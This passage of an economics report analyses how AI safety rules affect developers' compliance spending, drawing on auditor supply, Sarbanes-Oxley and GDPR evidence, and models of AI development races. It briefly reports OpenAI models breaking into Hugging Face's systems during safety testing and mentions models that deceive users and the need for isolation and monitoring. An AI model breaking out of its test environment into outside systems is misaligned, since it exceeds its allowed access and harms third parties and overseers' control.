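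Developers compete for the same safety staff. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a safety researcher post at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. One developer can meet a new rule by hiring evaluators away from another developer or from METR, but the whole industry cannot. If all developers must expand their testing in the same year, much of the extra spending will go to higher pay.

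If the price of staff in the illustration rises from 1 to 1.2 while the testing systems are fixed, reaching the floor costs 3.13 instead of 2.77, and part of the increase is a pay rise for people the developer already employed. Under an incentive, the developer could respond to higher pay by hiring fewer people, but a floor removes that choice, so a shortage of specialists makes the jump in spending larger. It probably makes the later fall larger too, since pay should fall as more people train for the work. If there is nobody left to hire, the developer cannot reach the floor at any price and has to delay its model or break the rule.

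Other shortages result from the developers' own decisions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they cannot run large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. A legal right of access could relieve these shortages almost at once, though somebody would still have to pay for the computing.

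Some inputs may stay expensive however many evaluators there are. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that requires models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it. Canal said the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices, so training more evaluators would do little to lower them.

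### The supply of auditors

The new laws create more predictable demand for auditors than for any other scarce input. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois requires yearly audits from January 2028. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes a letter in which business groups call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without common standards or enough resources for complex audits. The groups were opposing a bill on auditors, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but supporters of auditing also see a shortage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists increasing the supply of auditors quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges.

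Anthropic has given a METR team of six the same access to its systems as its own employees have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit such a company, and says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a team of six, they would need 36 people, slightly more than METR's entire staff.

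California passed two laws in September 2026 that could increase the supply of AI auditors, though mostly after demand for them has risen. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect the same day, so the designations will probably come too late for the first audits there. AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers.

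The register could make auditors scarcer at first if some are slow to join or decide that the fees and duties aren't worth it. Strict independence rules would have a similar effect, and the legislature softened one of them. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. The change makes auditing more attractive to people who may later want to work at a developer, but it also gives them a reason to please the companies they audit.

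AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements. Accounting firms already know how to check whether a company follows its own written procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires, so the supply of such audits could grow fairly fast. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes other skills, and the supply of those audits may grow much more slowly. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can see and how little it has to take on trust. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible, so no developer could comply with a law that required them today, however much it spent.

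*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) does not require any developer to hire one of the new organisations. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 813 is therefore a weak incentive to spend on safety, while Illinois's audit duty works like a floor on safety spending.

The two laws could therefore push spending in opposite directions as audits get cheaper. Suppose an audit costs $5 million in 2028 and $3 million in 2031 (invented figures). In Illinois, every large developer must buy one audit a year, so each developer's bill falls by $2 million. In California, three developers expect an audit to save them $6 million, $4 million and $2 million in court. Only the first buys one in 2028, but the first two do in 2031, so their combined spending rises from $5 million to $6 million. Spending under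 an incentive grows only if the lower price leads developers to buy enough additional audits. If the second developer expected to save only $2.5 million, it would not buy an audit at either price, and total spending would fall to $3 million.

### Where the illustration fails

The fall in spending under a floor depends on the floor staying the same. In the illustration, spending falls from 2.77 to 2.66 as the developer adjusts. If the government meanwhile raised the floor from 1.21 to 1.243, less than 3%, spending would end at 2.77 again, with no overall fall. The EU's testing duty could tighten in this way, and so could the criteria for California's verification organisations, which the agency must keep revising as technology and best practice develop. A draft federal bill described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would require large developers to have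 independent verification twice a year. At the invented 2031 price, two audits would cost $6 million a year, more than the single audit in 2028.

Models also change so quickly that testing systems go out of date, whereas the developer in the illustration keeps the benefit of the systems it builds. Axios reports that many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer show what the models can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If a good testing system takes a year to build and a new generation of models makes it useless a year later, the developer spends much of its time in something like the short run, and its spending would stay close to the initial peak.

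The kind of testing system a developer needs can also change. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Developers that designed their testing for the weeks before release may have to rebuild it around training, with better isolation and monitoring. The illustration leaves out two other influences on spending: new methods can make testing cheaper, and rivals may change how much a developer wants to spend.

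In the formula, staff and testing systems are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. But automated tests may replace human testers. If they do, a developer might hire testers in the first year and let them go in the third, even under an incentive. For a small rise in the value of safety, total spending would still grow at least as much in the long run as in the short run, but a researcher who counted only safety staff would see their number rise and then fall, and could mistake the incentive for a floor.

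S stands for actual safety, which no regulator can observe directly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer under pressure from regulators will choose the measures that satisfy them, which may not be those that reduce risk most for the money. If spending falls under a floor, the accounts therefore won't show whether the developer has found a cheaper way to be safe or has learned which tests the regulator accepts.

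Safety work may also improve the product. Tests that reveal how a model deceives its users can help make it more reliable, and customers pay for reliability. Suppose each unit of safety brings in another 0.3 of revenue, on top of the 3 it was already worth. The developer would then choose S = 1.21 in the long run without any rule, and a floor at that level would not bind. But if it discovered the extra revenue only because the floor had forced it to test more, it would keep spending 2.66 even if the government repealed the rule.

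## Set-up costs, learning and new methods

Even without a better mix of staff and testing systems, spending under an unchanged rule can fall because a company has to set up its compliance work only once. In the first year, it has to write procedures, build records and decide what the vaguer phrases of the law mean. Employees are slow because the work is new to them, and lawyers and consultants do much of it at high daily rates. A year later, the procedures exist, employees work faster and the company needs fewer advisers.

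How far the cost falls depends on how often each duty recurs. A developer needs to do some things only once, such as adopting a copyright policy for the EU, writing its first safety framework and setting up a way to report incidents. After that, it only keeps them up to date. Other duties recur at fixed intervals, such as California's yearly framework review, New York's ownership statement every two years and, from 2028, Illinois's yearly audit. Each new model also requires a published report in California and, in the EU, technical documentation, a summary of the training material and, for the most capable models, an evaluation. Incident notices are due when incidents occur.

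### A cost path with learning

A learning curve describes how the cost of a task falls as people repeat it. If a developer's first model report costs c, a common form of the curve puts the cost of the nth report at

c × n^(−b),

where b measures how fast people learn. With b = 0.32, a report costs 20% less each time the number of reports doubles.

Suppose a developer pays $5 million to set up its compliance systems, $2 million for its yearly duties in the first year and $1 million for its first model report (all invented figures). The yearly duties and the reports both get cheaper along this curve. The table, in millions of dollars, compares a developer that releases two models every year with one that releases two in the first year and doubles that number each year.

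| Year | Set-up | Yearly duties | Reports: two models a year | Total | Reports: releases double yearly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The developer that releases two models a year ends up paying about a quarter of its first-year bill. The other developer's bill also falls after the set-up year but then rises to $7.2 million, even though its average report now costs 63% less than its first. If releases keep growing at a steady rate, the total bill for reports eventually grows too, unless each doubling of experience cuts the cost per report by at least half.

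Developers have some control over the number of reports. California requires a report for each new or substantially modified model, so a company might combine small changes into one large release, or argue that an update is not substantial.

### Internal-control costs under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American accounting law has a much longer record of compliance costs than AI law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate and make fraud harder. Companies above a certain size must also pay an independent auditor to check these controls. Illinois's audit of AI developers will also mostly examine procedures rather than the product.

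Companies badly underestimated the first-year cost of complying with section 404. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed its members, whose average estimate was $1.93 million in January 2004 and $3.14 million in July, according to *Ask FERF Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance*. By March 2005, when most of the bills had come in, the average was $4.36 million. Different members answered each time, which may explain part of the increase.

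The average cost then fell to $3.8 million in 2005, 16.3% less than the year before, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006). Outside costs such as software and consultants fell by 22.7%, staff time by 11.8%, and the auditors' fees for checking the controls by 13%. In 2006 the average was $2.9 million, 35% below the first year, and the business publication CFO reported that Financial Executives International put the decline down largely to efficiency and learning. The auditors' fees fell by only 0.8% that year. Auditors have to repeat their tests every year, and they may keep some of what they save as profit. The average for 2007 was $1.7 million, but the association's *FEI Survey* (2008) warns against comparing this directly with 2006 because the respondents had changed.

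Economists at the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, ran a larger survey in the winter of 2008–09 (SEC 2009). They sorted companies by the value of their publicly held shares and by how many years each had been paying for the audit. The table gives the average cost of section 404 as a percentage of a company's assets.

| Years of experience | Shares worth $50–150 million | $150–700 million | Over $700 million |
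|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.61% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0.58% | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 4 or more | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.08% |

Among the smallest companies, the compliance cost as a percentage of assets falls by about a quarter after the first year and then stays flat, which fits a set-up cost followed by a fixed yearly cost. Among mid-sized companies, it falls by more and keeps falling. But different rows mostly cover different companies, and a company's percentage also falls if its assets grow while its compliance costs stay the same.

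The regulators had also made the rules easier in 2007, after complaints about the cost. They gave managers new guidance and dropped audit procedures they considered unnecessary. The average company's cost fell from $2.87 million in the last year before the reform to $2.33 million in the first year after it, but the survey alone can't show how much of that decrease came from learning. The figures for smaller companies suggest that the reform mattered a good deal. Before it, companies in their second year paid more on average than companies in their first ($1.08 million against $755,000), but after it they paid less ($537,000 against $760,000). These groups contain only 42 to 62 companies each, but the figures are a reason not to attribute the whole drop between the first and second years to learning.

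The evidence that companies replace outside advisers is firmer. Average spending on outside vendors fell from $438,000 before the reform to $311,000 after it, and companies expected to spend $222,000 the following year, about half the original amount. They expected the cost of their own staff's time to fall by only a fifth over the same period.

More recent figures show that audit fees rose and did not fall afterwards. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from the audit of internal controls. The median company's audit fees rose by $80,000 in the year before the requirement began, because some companies paid for a practice run. They rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year of the requirement and by another $47,000 the year after. GAO used total audit fees because auditors seldom bill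 separately for the internal controls audit.

The strongest evidence against a lasting decline comes from a comparison of companies just above and just below the size limit for the audit, $75 million in publicly held shares. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited describe it on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies close to the limit should be similar except for the audit, so the gap between them estimates R, the response to the rule. From 2004 to 2015, the audit raised a company's audit fees by about 50% and its selling and administrative expenses by about 25%. These gaps did not narrow in the first few years. They shrank in 2009 and 2010 and returned to roughly their early levels from 2011, after the inspectors who oversee audit firms had begun to examine the testing of controls more closely.

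This result and the surveys can both be right, because the surveys track what companies spend on section 404, while McCallen and colleagues measured how much more those companies spend than exempt ones. They also studied only small companies, for which the SEC's figures show little saving after the second year. The 25% is a rough figure because administrative expenses cover far more than compliance.

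Closer inspection may have raised costs elsewhere too. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the demands of the audit inspectors. Officials from the inspection body replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. This is only one company's account, but a rule may become more expensive to follow even if its text stays the same.

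The SEC may soon show what happens when such a duty ends. Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes* describes a proposal to require the audit only of companies with more than $2 billion in publicly held shares. The comment period closed in July 2026. If companies below the new limit keep paying for the audit, they presumably find it useful. If most of them drop it, twenty years of practice will not have led them to pay for it voluntarily.

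### Data protection and effects that fade

Companies can also respond to a new rule by doing less of what it covers, which is often quicker and easier to undo than building a compliance system. The EU's law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Many websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and every vendor that handles personal data is a legal risk to the site.

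Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites that faced larger penalties dropped more vendors. Because sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most.

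A researcher who looked only at the first week would have greatly overstated the law's lasting effect on vendors. The fading also resembles the dip in Sarbanes-Oxley costs before the inspectors returned, since in both cases the effect lasted where officials kept watching. But the GDPR study measured vendors rather than spending, so we can't tell from it whether websites kept paying lawyers and privacy staff after the vendors came back. An AI developer could react similarly by holding back a feature in Europe for a few months, which would hardly show up in its safety spending.

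### Regulators' forecasts and what happened

If companies learn and invent cheaper methods, forecasts of a rule's cost should usually turn out too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

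Rules from the two main federal agencies cost less in total than forecast, largely because they removed less pollution than the agencies expected. Some firms did not comply, and some had less pollution to remove in the first place. Forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high, so cheaper methods were often not the main reason. If an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, it forecasts a total of $20 million. If only 60 of them comply, the total is $12 million, even though each of those 60 still spends $200,000.

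Rules that use economic incentives, such as pollution fees and tradable permits, are the exception. In an earlier version of the study, Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in their sample. The best-known example is the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Industry had forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but permits were trading at about $150 by the late 1990s. Scrubbers, which clean the gas from power stations, typically removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide, while forecasters had assumed 80–85%. Power companies also found that they could mix much more low-sulphur coal into their fuel than engineers had thought possible. Some of the saving from low-sulphur coal came from competition among railways, which the permit market did not cause.

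Freedom to choose a method probably helps under other kinds of rule too. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws that lesson from the US Environmental Protection Agency's reassessment of the cost of its mercury rule. The first year of Sarbanes-Oxley shows that cost forecasts can also be far too low, at least when companies make them for work that is new to them.

These results make it risky to lower a forecast of AI compliance costs, such as The Future Society's, by a standard percentage. If compliance costs less than expected, researchers would have to find out whether developers had learned to test more cheaply or were testing less.

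### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that strict environmental rules push firms to innovate. With a co-author he later argued that the gains could cover part of the cost of complying, or even more than all of it. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separate three versions of this Porter hypothesis:

- **Narrow:** rules encourage innovation if they set a result and leave the method to the firm.
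- **Weak:** a rule leads firms to look for cheaper ways of meeting it, though they may still end up worse off than without the rule.
- **Strong:** firms overlook profitable ideas until a rule forces them to rethink, so a rule can raise their profits.

Jaffe and Palmer used data on American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its spending on research and development (R&D) was about 1.5% higher the following year. They found this by comparing each industry with itself over time. A comparison between industries gives the opposite result, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend little on pollution control.

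The number of patents did not rise with compliance spending. The extra research may have produced little, or the patents may have gone to the makers of pollution-control equipment, who are counted in another industry. Compliance spending is also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, since a firm can spend a lot because it complies inefficiently.

Researchers who counted only environmental patents did find an effect. Lanjouw and Mody, whose work Jaffe and Palmer summarise, found that these patents increased one to two years after compliance costs did. Brunnermeier and Cohen later found a similar link in the United States, according to Carrion Flores (2019). These studies support the weak version, that firms look for ways to meet a rule, and suggest that this takes them a year or more.

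That research may replace other research. Kneller and Manderson (2010) studied British manufacturing from 2000 to 2006 and found that pressure to cut pollution raised environmental R&D but not total R&D. They suggest that the environmental R&D may have crowded out more productive work. Jaffe and Palmer note that this can happen in the short run because the supply of researchers is more or less fixed, so a project that adds researchers takes them from other projects.

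Sarbanes-Oxley may have had a similar effect. Allen (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that the internal-control audit may reduce young firms' investment in innovation and the results of that investment. According to GAO, one biotechnology company estimated that an exemption would save it about $1 million in 2020 and said it would put the money into research. The company was writing to the regulator about a proposed exemption, so it had reason to promise an attractive use of the savings. An AI developer might likewise pay for a new duty with money it would otherwise have spent on voluntary research.

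It is less clear whether innovation offsets the cost of complying with a rule. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse, 2001) examined productivity, the output a firm gets from its inputs, in 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec from 1985 to 1994. When investment in pollution control rose, productivity growth fell in the same year, showed no clear change in the next and rose in the two years after that. The average effect was a loss of 0.07 percentage points at first and a gain of about 0.1 points over the four years. Earlier studies had measured only the same-year effect, so they would have missed the later gain.

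The results by sector are less favourable to Porter. The most polluting sectors lost productivity heavily in the first two years and had not recovered the loss after four, although Lanoie and colleagues had expected them to gain most because they had the most waste to eliminate. The gains appeared in cleaner sectors and in those that compete with foreign firms. With only 102 observations, the study is too small to settle the matter.

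Critics also argue that the theory's success stories are anecdotes, and that a firm seeking profit would find profitable improvements without a regulator's help. The second objection is too strong if managers have limited time and look for savings only where they expect them. Still, it means that anyone who claims a rule will pay for itself has to show it, and the Quebec study is weak evidence for such a claim.

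### What carries over to AI developers

Sarbanes-Oxley is probably a good guide to the cost of documentation, incident reporting and audits of procedures, because that work is much the same in any industry. AI developers can expect an expensive first year, followed by a quick fall in advisers' fees but continuing audit costs. The first-year peak may be lower for the largest developers, because they published safety frameworks before any state required them and can reuse their California compliance systems in New York and Illinois.

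Testing AI models is different because the models keep changing. A company's accounts work much the same way from year to year, so last year's test of a control is still useful. A new AI model may have abilities that its developer has no test for. Experience then makes it cheaper to write up the results, but not necessarily to find out what the model can do.

Automated safety testing, such as Anthropic's system for attacking its own classifiers, could lower that cost. Suppose a manual test costs $500,000 per model, while an automated system costs $3 million to build and $100,000 per run (invented figures). The system would save $400,000 per model and recover its building cost with the eighth. A developer that releases sixteen models a year would reach that point in six months, but one that releases two would need four years, by which time the system may be out of date. Frequent releases keep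 the cost of reporting high, but they also make automating the tests worthwhile.

Automation may well raise costs before it lowers them. Finance executives told GAO that auditors have to check new compliance software during its first year, which makes the audit more expensive. An AI auditor would likewise have to check that an automated tester finds the dangers a skilled person would find.

Cheaper tests can also lead to more testing. At $100,000 a run, a developer could test a model twenty times during training for $2 million, four times the price of the single manual test. If the law requires only one test before release, the developer can keep the saving. But under the EU's state-of-the-art standard, regulators may expect repeated tests once somebody has shown they are affordable. Jaffe and Palmer cite an argument by McCain that firms hold back from better pollution controls when they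 expect regulators to respond with tighter standards. An AI developer with a cheap new test might not disclose it for the same reason.

The comparison with sulphur dioxide fails because AI safety is harder to measure. An instrument in a chimney measures how much gas a power station emits, so the owner can prove that a new method works and sell the permits the station no longer needs. AI safety has no comparable unit, so a developer cannot prove as easily that a cheaper test works.

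Current AI rules also give developers little reason to invent methods that make models much safer. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) advises governments, where conditions favour innovation, to set long-term goals that assume costs will fall. No AI law yet sets such a goal. The state laws let developers choose the method, as the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis recommends, but they also let them choose the result. A company can therefore save money by producing its reports more cheaply, and innovation seems most likely at first in reporting.

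The strong version of Porter's argument looks plausible for only some kinds of safety work. Porter reasoned that pollution is wasted material, so cutting it can save money. Making a model less deceptive may also pay for itself, because customers value reliability. But stopping a model from helping with biological weapons brings in hardly any revenue, and the filters sometimes block legitimate biologists' requests. New methods can make compliance cheaper for that kind of work, but they are unlikely to make it profitable.

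## Competition between developers

A developer that finds a cheaper way to test its models can spend the saving on more safety work or on finishing its next model sooner. The same chips and many of the same researchers can do either job, so the choice depends partly on how close its rivals are. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead.

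A rule can reduce a developer's fear of falling behind by slowing its rivals too. How much it reduces that fear depends on whether the rule applies to all rivals, only some, or only those in one country.

### Which rivals the rule binds

In a hypothetical example, a careful developer spends $60 million a year on safety plus half of whatever its rival spends, because it can be more cautious when its rival is cautious too. The rival is careless and spends half of what the careful developer spends. Both rules hold only if the careful developer spends $80 million and the careless one spends $40 million.

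A government then sets a safety spending floor of $70 million. The careless developer now has to spend that much. The careful developer already spends more than the floor, but it also raises its spending, to $95 million. If the floor covered only the careful developer, neither developer would change its spending.

A floor of $100 million would require both developers to spend more than they originally did. The table shows what each spends under the floor, in millions of dollars.

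| Whom the $100 million floor covers | Careful developer | Careless developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Only the careful developer | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Both | 110 | 100 | 210 |

A rule that covers only the careful developer achieves a third of the increase, and only if the careless developer responds by spending more too. If the careless developer instead cut 50 cents from its safety budget for every dollar the careful one added, hoping to pull ahead, its budget would fall to $30 million and total safety spending would rise by only $10 million. Economists who model AI races disagree about whether developers respond to a rival's extra safety spending by spending more or less themselves.

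### Why more developers can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

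When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. A firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, which is less likely among six firms than among two. Speed raises a firm's chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, and with six firms it has more to gain this way because its rivals' combined chance is larger.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the developer that builds it first, and doom costs every developer 100. The chance of doom is half the share of resources that the winner puts into speed. If q is that chance and n the number of developers, AGI's arrival is worth

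100 × (1 − q)/n − 100 × q

to each of them on average. Developers value a gain 10% less for each year they must wait. With a small budget, a developer that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 5% a year, and with a large budget at 50% a year.

| Developers | Small budgets: share on speed | Small budgets: chance of doom | Large budgets: share on speed | Large budgets: chance of doom | Value of AGI's arrival to each |
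|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 23.9% | 43% | 21.4% | +14 to +18 |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 50% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 55% | 27.4% | 58% | 29.1% | −15 to −17 |

In this example, AGI's arrival is bad for the average developer if there are more than three developers, yet all of them keep racing. A developer that dropped out would still suffer if doom occurred and would give up only its chance of winning. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

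Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer below the critical number of developers and more dangerous above it. Below that number, AGI is worth having on average, so developers are impatient for it. Bigger budgets shorten the wait, so developers gain less by hurrying and can put a larger share into safety. Above that number, AGI is bad for developers on average, so each has a reason to hold back and postpone it. If all of them have bigger budgets, AGI will arrive so soon that holding back would delay it only a little, so they put more into speed.

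A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many developers and increase it in one with few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The result is hard to apply because nobody knows the critical number for real AI developers. In the example, the critical number would rise from three to four if each developer's loss from doom were 50 instead of 100, and executives may well disagree by more than that about how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe.

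### One developer's restraint and a rule for everyone

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a commitment would achieve. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research, which makes models more powerful. Each lab's share stays fixed from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses the top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

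Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the total risk. If the labs decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 0.25 percentage points. That is r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A lab that races demands a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first part is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second part is the chance of winning that the lab would give up. With Gan's values (κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the lab demands 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would demand if they acted together.

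| Policy | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None: three labs race | 50% at each lab | 75% |
| One lab cuts its research almost to zero | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab must put 25% of its computing into safety | 75% at each lab | 54% |
| Every lab must limit its research | 0.06% at each lab | 6% |

Restraint by one lab alone achieves about a quarter of what the common limit does. The other two labs slow down in this case, but Gan finds that for small changes they do so only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway. Otherwise they speed up.

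The third policy, a safety floor, raises safety's share of computing from 5% to 25%. But the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, so the race undoes part of the floor's effect. The labs lose nothing by dropping customers because the model leaves out customer revenue. Real developers could hardly stop serving customers, so they would probably offset much less of the floor.

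Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Each lab still gains as much from hurrying, so the race does not slow down. The accord's audits can reduce risk only by getting labs to do more or better safety work. This follows almost directly from assuming that audits do not affect the pace of research. But audit findings that led a company to postpone an AI system would slow it down. Gan's model also does not cover how well the audits work.

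The percentages describe a scenario and are not predictions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing into research, which means the model can't show that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common limit still lowers it to about 4%, but a racing lab accepts a month's delay in exchange for a 1.7-point reduction.

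Sharing discoveries could slow the race even without a limit on development. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in the theoretical model all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Current disclosure rules would not have this effect, because they cover safety practices and risks but let labs keep research discoveries secret.

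### Pacing without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down without any rule requiring it. Each firm can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any time. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness. It rises at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

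The outcome depends on the risk of disaster above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at rate β as its rival's do. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. Of the two strategies, only all-out racing is an equilibrium if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only permanent pacing is if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Between those two values, both are equilibria.

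The lower limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. This is larger because the rival's progress also reduces the pacing firm's profits. Between these limits, both firms prefer pacing together to racing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of top speed, so the firms race when the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.3. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace at the same risk because they have less to gain from racing.

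A common rule would have different long-run effects in the three risk ranges, though Fudenberg and Koh do not model such a rule. At low risk, the firms would go back to racing as soon as the rule ended. At high risk, they could pace themselves without it. In the middle range, a temporary rule might have a lasting effect, because once each firm expects the other to pace, neither has a reason to race.

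Secrecy makes pacing harder. If safety advances at half of top speed and a firm can use a new model internally for a year before its rival finds out, the firm can build a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside the company could help rivals find out sooner. California's reports on models in internal use go to a state office, so they do less to reassure a rival.

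The model shows when the firms would give safety research more time, but not whether they would spend more on it, because the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they spend.

### Who gives up computing power for safety

A developer that has to do more safety research can take the computing power from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options for a single lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. A regulator caps how much service customers may lose. It also limits the delay to 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

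Taking computing from capability research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that would be freed when the research is finished. In the main scenario, all the extra computing for safety should come from customers' share if they would get more than 63.5% of total computing once the research is finished. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

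The answer also depends on the share of computing that already goes to research. If that share is above about 64%, cutting research computing becomes the cheaper option whatever happens later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that such a lab should slow its capability work. But the 73% includes computing for free users and for the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

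Under the best timing, safety's share of computing jumps and then falls. One of the best plans Gan found gives safety 26% of computing for roughly the first 12 of 18 months and 5% after that. Safety knowledge gained early makes all the later, more dangerous models safer, and computing for customers is worth less early on because the models are weaker. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, while a constant safety share of 15% lowers it only to 58% with the same loss to customers. A falling safety share can therefore be part of a good plan, although competitive pressure would produce the same fall.

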